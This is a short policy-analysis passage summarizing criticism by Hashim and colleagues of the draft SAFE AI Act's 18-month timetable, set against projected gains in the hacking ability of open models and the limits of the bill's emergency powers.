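Hashim and colleagues mainly criticize the SAFE AI Act's timetable, because most of the measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in December 2026, those measures would start in June 2028. If the lag that AISI measured still holds, open models will match the hacking ability of today's best closed models between April and July 2027, about a year before the measures start. The emergency powers would start almost immediately and could stop an American company from publishing or hosting a model. They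 could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, and a Chinese developer could still publish from abroad.
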